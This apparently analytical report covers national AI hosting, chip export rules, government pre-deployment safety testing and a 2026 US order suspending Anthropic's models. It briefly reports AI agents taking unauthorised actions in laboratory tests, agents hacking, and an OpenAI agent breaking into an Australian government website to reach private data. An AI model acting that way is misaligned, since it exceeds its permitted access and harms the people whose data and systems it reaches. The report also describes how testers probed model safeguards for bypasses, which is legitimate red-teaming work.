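Officials gave several opening dates during 2026. In May, Al Otaiba said that the first chips had arrived and that 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) gave the third quarter as the expected date for the first phase, while officials cited in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave a target of 500 megawatts by the end of the year. G42 said in September that work was going as planned. In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything beyond it was only planned.

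There is therefore reasonably good evidence of construction and the arrival of some chips, though the evidence for the chips is the ambassador's own statement. None of these accounts confirms that the site is running models for anyone. Abu Dhabi's permit pilot uses chips in the UAE, but they may be in another data centre, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have data centres in the country.

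War has also changed the plan. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was reconsidering the 5-gigawatt campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Planners were considering underground halls, air defences and, for military data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it was, with some added protection.

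Dispersal has technical drawbacks. Large training runs work best with the chips close together, and each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Inference suffers much less, since separate sites can answer separate requests. A dispersed campus would therefore still suit a ministry that wants answers from a model, but would be worse for a developer that wants to train one. The strikes also weaken a common argument for local hosting. It protects a government from some foreign decisions, but exposes the service to attacks on the country's own territory, when the government may need it most.

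### How many chips a national share would be

A data centre's power capacity gives a rough estimate of how many chips it can run. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell-generation chips, lists a maximum draw of about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Assuming that cooling, storage and networking add a quarter, each chip needs about 2.2 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts is enough for about 90,000 chips. The Norwegian plan has a similar ratio, with 230 megawatts for 100,000 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each. If the 200 megawatts covers only the computing equipment, the number rises to about 110,000.

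The table applies different national shares to the 90,000 chips of the first 200 megawatts. The full gigawatt would hold about five times as many. The last column shows how long each share would take to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which used 2.79 million chip-hours according to its developer. These estimates treat a Blackwell chip as no faster than the older chips DeepSeek used, and assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips.

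| National share of the first 200 megawatts | Chips | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not possible |
| One fifth, as in the reports of May 2025 | 18,000 | 6.5 days |
| One third | 30,000 | 4 days |
| All | 90,000 | 1.3 days |

A fifth is a lot of computing for a government that wants to run models. NATO's cyber defence work with OpenAI averaged about 116,000 tokens a second in its busiest month. If a chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, which is probably a cautious estimate for work that is mostly reading, that load would occupy about 120 chips. At the same rate, the 18,000 chips could process about 140,000 tokens a day for each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents.

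The same share is respectable for training but below the frontier. Developers now train their strongest models on clusters several times that size, and they need chips for failed experiments as well as for the final training run.

All of this assumes that the share is a right to use the chips freely. If G42 holds 18,000 chips and may load any model, the UAE has a fallback when an American developer withdraws. If the share is only a discount on OpenAI's service, the UAE has no fallback when OpenAI withdraws that service. If no contract reserves capacity for a country, its share is zero and the ministry competes for capacity with every other customer in the region.

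### Norway, Britain, South Korea and Australia

Norway's project has a clear design, but it is uncertain how close the site has come to its target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, or how much of the site OpenAI will use.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nscale and Nvidia. It said it would explore using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, for work where the location of the computing matters. At 2.2 kilowatts each, 31,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the 200 megawatts due to open first in the UAE. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and said work would go ahead once regulation and energy costs allowed. The British government has a domestic AI programme and a safety institute with early access to models, but neither could make the project profitable for OpenAI.

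The South Korean plan was looser from the start. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to evaluate sites outside the Seoul area with the science ministry, explore a data centre with SK Telecom, and assess further capacity with several Samsung companies. None of these agreements committed anyone to build, and it is unclear whether any of the studies has led to construction. The announcement was more concrete about supply from South Korean companies, with Samsung and SK Hynix planning to make more memory chips for Stargate.

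The UAE's project seems to have gone furthest, and its government is the one that plans power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. That may be why, but four projects at different stages are too few to show it.

Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Anthropic wants to train its Claude models in Australia, one of a handful of countries it is considering as a second location for training data centres. Training can take place far from cities because no users are waiting for a response, so Australia's land and energy are an attraction. But the developer would normally use all of a training site's capacity itself, so Australia would get investment and perhaps some bargaining power, while its ministries would get no computing unless the government negotiated for it. Anthropic would also need clarity on what material it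 may use for training, since compensation for copyright holders remains unresolved.

David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, argues that the United States should spread its risks by building data centres in trusted countries. After the strikes on the Gulf, that is a serious argument for Australia. But even if American companies put their machines there, Australian agencies could still lack access to the models trained on them.

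### From country tiers to separate deals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, decides which shipments of advanced chips need a licence.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan and Norway, could import advanced chips almost freely. The Chinese territory of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were effectively barred. Everyone else fell into a middle group with national limits. The basic limit for each country through 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS calculates this measure from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Buyers approved as trusted data-centre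 operators could place some large orders outside the limit.

Many American partners were in the middle group. It included six of the thirteen countries in OpenAI's programme: Chile, Malta, Singapore, the UAE, and the NATO members Estonia and Greece. Stargate UAE's first 90,000 chips would have been about four times the basic national limit, so the project would have needed special approval.

Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing among other things that it insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally remove it until November 2026.

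Negotiations with individual governments took its place. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, G42's allowance would use less than two fifths of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Using the rest would require further licences, or chips that American companies bring in under their own licences.

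The agreement with Qatar is the clearest on national shares. Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 of these, a third of the total, are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. QAI's share alone would more than fill the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, but these numbers are ceilings, and Qatar may not have ordered any chips. The deal requires controls on physical and remote access to the chips and identity checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance.

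Deals of this kind let a favoured government import far more than it could under the tiers. They also let Washington ask for things unrelated to chip security, such as investment in the United States. With published limits, every government at least knew in advance what it could import. Now a government learns its allowance by negotiating, and a later administration may renegotiate it.

### The November 2026 chip rule

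The order that removed the tiers also introduced new controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file reports. A separate requirement applies to the UAE, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

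The exemption directly affects who owns the chips. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one and wait, even though Singapore's government is one of OpenAI's partners. Whatever BIS intended, the cheapest and fastest way to get computing in these five countries is now to let an American company own and run it.

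The rule also restricts whom a data centre can serve after the chips arrive. An operator needs a licence if it provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to firms with parents there. That is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, or some 330 of the Blackwell chips in the example above, and is less than half a per cent of the chips in Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. One sizeable Chinese customer could therefore bring a whole site under the requirement. Operators have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS assumes the worst if a data centre won't provide enough information. A host government that wanted its national data centre to serve Chinese firms as well as American ones would need the US government's permission.

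BIS has loosened the rules in one respect by removing the Diffusion Rule's control on exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. A developer no longer needs a licence under that provision to place such weights in a foreign data centre, but the directive of June 2026 showed that the US government has other ways to keep foreigners from using a model.

### The American SI Exports Program

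The US government also helps sell the AI technology it licenses. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025 required the Commerce Department to set up a programme within 90 days to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad, and the department launched it on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It is now called the American SI Exports Program solely because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

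Companies apply in consortia, each of which has to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from the United States. Foreign companies may join unless they or their owners are in China, Hong Kong or Macau. Applicants have to name a target market and the foreign competition in it, and their case is stronger where a buyer might otherwise choose Chinese technology.

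The department received 78 applications and on 16 November 2026 chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. Selection brings government support but no sale, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out. American commercial diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign governments as a menu. Chosen consortia get faster review of export licences, introductions to foreign officials and priority for federal finance, according to Stan's (2026) *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

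The menu makes it easier for a foreign ministry to buy everything from one group of American suppliers. That saves a small administration a lot of technical work, but it may leave the ministry without a separate supplier for any layer. A second route, open since 30 November, is more flexible because companies can form a group for a single deal and supply only the layers the buyer lacks. A country with its own data centre could use this route to buy a model and security tools while keeping control of its machines.

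Finance could matter more than introductions. The executive order lists loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) among the available tools. EXIM is a federal agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods, or guarantees a commercial bank's loan to them, so that the American exporter gets paid and the buyer repays over years. This suits chips and servers, which are expensive and exported as goods, much better than it suits model subscriptions. Such a loan would also tie the recipient to an American supplier for the financed equipment, and the recipient would have to keep repaying even if a later export restriction made the equipment less useful. The programme offers priority referral, but EXIM still has to approve the loan.

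Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as an instrument of economic policy abroad, and that it risks merely approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Early evidence supports this concern. Stargate UAE was agreed two months before the executive order, and Salesforce, one of the companies leading a consortium, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme could still make a difference for a poorer country that cannot pay for a data centre without a loan, but the list of selected sellers does not show whether it will. It will have made a difference if countries sign contracts that they could not have financed or licensed before.

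The administration also plans to name more than two dozen companies "AI national champions" to help them compete for foreign customers, the Wall Street Journal reported on 15 November 2026. *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic may be among them, and that federal help under the export programme remains conditional. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, and the legal effect of the designation is unknown. If the government confers it, ministries negotiating with these companies will find it harder to tell commercial offers from American foreign policy.

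## Safety testing and safety help

A government that has a model and the chips to run it still has to find out whether the model is safe to use. Few ministries have staff who could do that, so they depend on safety assistance, meaning the testing, safeguards, security advice and training that accompany a model. Developers give some of this help to governments, but government institutes also lend experts to developers, which improves the developers' products. Both sides tend to call all of it "collaboration", which makes it hard to tell who is helping whom.

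| Help | Who gives it | What the receiver gains | What the giver gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built into a model | Developer | Fewer harmful answers, with no work of its own | Less misuse of its product |
| Security advice | Developer | Faster repair of its networks | Knowledge of a customer's needs, perhaps later sales |
| Staff training | Developer | Staff who can use the tool | Users accustomed to its products |
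| Early access to a model | Developer | Time to prepare defences | Expert testing and political goodwill |
| Pre-deployment testing | Government institute | Knowledge of faults before release | Knowledge of what new models can do |

Developers' help is useful to governments, though it also serves the developers. A developer knows better than anyone how its model fails, and a small administration has few other sources of advice. But civil servants who take a course from OpenAI learn on OpenAI's products, and little public evidence shows that such courses make AI use safer. The success criteria of Chile's joint committee with OpenAI include no safety measure, so a project could meet all of them while leaking personal data.

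### What a pre-deployment test involves

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. It often works with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure.

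The most detailed public account of a test comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes several versions of its models in 2025, from one with no protections to one with all of them. Testers need the unprotected version to measure what a model can do, because refusals lower its score and may stop once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

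The testers then attack the protected version. Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. Government specialists tried to write requests that would get past them. Anthropic showed them the classifier's score for each attempt, so they could tell when they were getting close. It also gave them internal descriptions of the safeguards and their known weaknesses. Attackers would normally have none of this information, so the testers can find a weakness long before an attacker does, but their success does not show that an attacker would have found it.

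Specialists from two governments tested Anthropic's safeguards, and the company acknowledged that their expertise in intelligence analysis and national security was unusual. When the testers got through, Anthropic changed the safeguards and they tried again. At critical stages, the testers and the company were in daily contact. One attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones open.

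Developers have provided all of this access voluntarily, and they decide which models to submit, when, and in which versions. In October 2025, a parliamentary question asked about making tests compulsory. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's evaluations as voluntary collaboration in his written answer and said that the institute had tested over 30 models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Decoder's lower count may cover only publicly known models. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies besides Google had recently given AISI early access, Narayan declined to give a running commentary (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There may be good commercial reasons for withholding this information, but doing so makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a developer stops cooperating.

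### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented result of 2026 from the AI Security Institute (AISI) concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One kind is capture-the-flag challenges, which each test one or a few skills. The model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder reports that no model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025.

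Real intrusions require many skills in sequence, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

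Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate. With three successes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker doesn't need a high success rate if failed attempts have no consequences. If attempts are independent and each has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). If each has a 7 per cent chance, the attacker's chance is still about 30 per cent.

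Failures matter in a real network because defenders may notice them. AISI was building harder tests with active defences, which suggests that nobody was defending the simulated network. A later version of Mythos also completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, again in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed, according to The Decoder. The results do not measure how often a model would succeed against a well-run power company.

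A cybersecurity agency can use a finding like this to decide how quickly the country's networks need repairs. Attackers can download models with published weights, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its home page that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a comparable model sometime between early August and early November 2026. That gives an agency a rough deadline for repairs, though a big jump in ability may take longer to copy.

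The warning time may have been shorter still. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relays the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. If so, restricting Mythos did less to limit access to these capabilities than it seemed, and strong test results do not translate directly into damage.

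The finding is of much less use to a ministry choosing a chatbot for its benefits office, because a high score at hacking does not show whether the model gets the rules on housing support right. The ministry would learn more from AISI's work in August, when its testers found agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions during laboratory tests. A ministry that planned to give an agent access to its records could respond by narrowing the agent's permissions. American legislators used the same work to put pressure on Anthropic. An oversight letter to the company, published by the office of US Rep. Casar, cites AISI's disclosure that agents running on Mythos 5 had engaged in hacking.

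### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

AISI's early access to Anthropic's models seemed secure in the spring. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, the publicly sold counterpart to Mythos, before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported the omission about a week later and called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter. A letter from AISI published that month, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve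 us*, supports this account. In it, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

Anthropic's reasons are less certain. Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. But the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Withholding Mythos 5.1 could therefore have been an isolated decision.

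That reading became harder to defend on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited unnamed sources, including a senior administration official, and attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. The American official said the US government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model.

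If the official was right about the policy, it may also have applied to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and said in its announcement only that it was working with the US government to expand access to American and foreign partners. The test of GPT-6 Astra fits the policy if American testers had finished their review first, but no one has said publicly whether they had.

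A policy of American testing first can have the same practical effect as a ban. If the developer releases the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets it too late for any faults to be fixed before release. AISI could then test the public version like any other customer, but without the unprotected version it would have trouble telling whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it.

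On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and credited lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly in New York and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had gathered the leading developers. The British government has publicly described its part in the reversal, but the main source for the American side is the Telegraph's report.

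Narayan also confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House request, as reported, concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of Google's model does not show that those two companies have resumed giving AISI early access. AISI was testing the model before its general release, but some customers may already have had it, because Google had announced it for a limited group of users on 30 September. Since then Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is unclear whether AISI saw either in advance. The government is reluctant to name models under test, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

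Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The episode revived an old objection to voluntary testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute which relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory tests. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with regulators able to block a release. An American law of this kind would secure CAISI's access, but it would not help AISI unless it recognised foreign testers. A British law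 could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not offered there.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, Anthropic and its customers also lost something when the company left AISI out, because British testers had been finding weaknesses in its safeguards. The autumn Budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money can pay for more testers, but they still can't test a model that its developer withholds.

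### Whether testing makes a ministry's use of AI safer

The usual case for this kind of safety assistance is that it lets governments deploy AI more safely. For a test by an institute such as AISI, the argument has three premises:

1. The test finds real faults in the model or its safeguards.
2. The result reaches the ministry that is deploying the model.
3. The ministry acts on the result, for instance by delaying the project or restricting what the model may do.

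There is good evidence that the tests find real faults. Anthropic published weaknesses in its own safeguards, which it had little reason to invent. In another written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said in March 2026 that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Neither source gives a count, and both the company and the minister have an interest in showing that the partnership works. The number of faults the testers miss is also unknown.

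AISI does not treat a good test result as proof of safety. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Reuters quotes the letter in a report carried by The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

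The letter is also the best evidence that AISI's conclusions reach people who can act on them. Burnham had asked the institute to publish it, and he cited it before a parliamentary committee the same day. But it concerned the overall direction of AI development, and a department deciding whether to buy a particular product needs much more specific findings. Those are harder to share, because a description of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers and AISI works with non-public details from developers. Even Parliament has had trouble reaching the institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee examining AI and the workforce complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

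There is even less evidence that ministries act on AISI's test results. The British government has used frontier models to look for flaws in its own systems, and Narayan said in October that two pilots had helped identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* mentions over 400 flaws found in internal hackathons and then patched, which may be part of the same total. The time taken to fix known weaknesses also fell from 50 days to eight, which Narayan credited to a central monitoring service. These are real gains if the figures hold up, but they show ministries using AI to defend themselves, not changing how they deploy a model because of something AISI found. Public evidence of such a change would be a department citing an AISI result as its reason for postponing a chatbot or removing an agent's access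 to a database.

Defence also has limits. In late November an attack forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a Fortune interview in which Narayan, a minister, argued that testing models is not enough.

A test can also make a ministry safer without the ministry knowing about it. If AISI reports a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, every customer gets the better version. The government cites this mechanism in a written answer, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, which claims that AISI's findings lead to changes in models before deployment and reduce the risk "from day one". The claim is plausible, because it requires only that the tests find faults and that developers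 fix them. The benefit also extends to other governments, so a Greek school or an Estonian ministry may be safer because of tests that British taxpayers paid for.

The protection is narrow, though. AISI and the developers have mostly described work on deliberate misuse, such as getting a model to help with an attack. An office that uses AI to answer letters from the public is more likely to suffer from wrong answers, badly handled records, or staff who stop checking the output. These risks depend on how the office sets up the system, which pre-release testing of the model cannot examine. An organisation with vetted access to a less restricted model also benefits less from improved safeguards, because the developer has relaxed some of them for it.

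### Institutes in Australia and Japan

Australia announced in November 2025 that it would set up an AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. The reason for having one may have become clearer during 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and accessed private data, according to remarks by Narayan reported in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. As far as the Australian government knows, the agent did not reach anyone's medical records.

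If the agent was working for OpenAI and not for Australian agencies, better testing of the models those agencies buy would not have prevented this. In such a case the host government mainly needs prompt notice from the developer and a record of what the agent did. It is unclear whether the new institute can demand either, or whether it has examined any frontier model before release. The leading developers are American, so its access is as uncertain as AISI's, and it has a much shorter history of useful work to offer in return.

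Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and security. The institute's main publications include guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them, which means attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses. A ministry can use these guides to test its own finished application, including the documents and databases it has connected to the model, without early access or any agreement with the developer beyond its ordinary contract. This is a better way to find the everyday faults that pre-release tests miss, but it doesn't show what the next model will be able to do. To learn that in advance, the Japanese institute also depends on developers, and in October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic.

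Countries with no institute of their own may be able to get help from Britain's AISI, whose expertise Burnham offered to other countries on 30 November. AISI could certainly teach them its methods and help them test models with published weights, which anyone can test without permission. Sharing its findings on unreleased American models would be more delicate, because the developers provide access voluntarily and might provide less if the results went to a dozen other governments.

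## Withdrawal of access and the June 2026 directive

Withdrawal here means ending or suspending access that a recipient already has. In June 2026 ENISA had an invitation to use Mythos but no working access, so it faced a refusal rather than a withdrawal. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the institute kept everything it was already using. A ministry that has built a service on a model can lose much more if its supplier or a foreign government takes the model away.

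### Forms of withdrawal

| Form | Who decides | Usual notice | What the recipient can still use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order against a product | Home government | Hours or none | Other models, even from the same developer | The directive of June 2026 |
| Supplier's decision | Developer or cloud operator | As the contract provides | Other suppliers' models | Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit in 2025 |
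| Sanctions against a person or body | Home government | Often none | Suppliers that don't have to obey the sanctions | The International Criminal Court's prosecutor |
| Technical failure | Nobody | None | Other sites or suppliers | Amazon's Gulf data centres after the Iranian strikes |
| Retirement | Developer | Weeks or months | The successor model | GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview, due to retire in February 2027 |

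The home government issues both product orders and sanctions, but they call for different precautions. When a product order withdraws one model, its many users can switch to another American model the same day. A sanctioned user can lose access to every American product and would then need a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5, the public version, passed many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

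At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Legally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

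The US first eased the directive on 26 June, after daily talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. An annex to his letter listed more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report cited in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Anthropic described the group it could now serve as US organisations. The exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 but one at France's own cybersecurity agency could not.

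Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 took longer to reach other countries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was still coordinating with the US government over its international Glasswing partners on the day the controls ended. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September.

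### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

The government said it was concerned about a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but it did not publish its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the government's reasoning, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when Anthropic refused.

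Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that it had received only verbal evidence of it. It reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and concluded that other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report showed equally well. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, and said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

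Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of the facts, although much of it comes from Anthropic. The company reports that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the American testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. According to Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. However, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little commercial reason to exaggerate. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. This makes it harder to take either side's account at face value.

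Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not exempt Britain from the order. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Washington consulted the institute.

Customers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An agency that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again in July.

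### The law behind the letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally changes export controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect at once. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Because the letter goes to one company, other suppliers and foreign customers may not learn its exact terms.

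*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal bases that Commerce cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the Export Administration Regulations that implement the act, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

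Suppose an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5. The model runs on a server in the United States, the weights stay there, and some text comes back. For the directive to cover this, four things have to be true:

1. The model is "technology" in the sense of the regulations, which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use some controlled item.
2. Answering the engineer's question releases that technology to her.
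3. A release to a foreign person counts as an export.
4. The risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence justifies a licence requirement for a Canadian.

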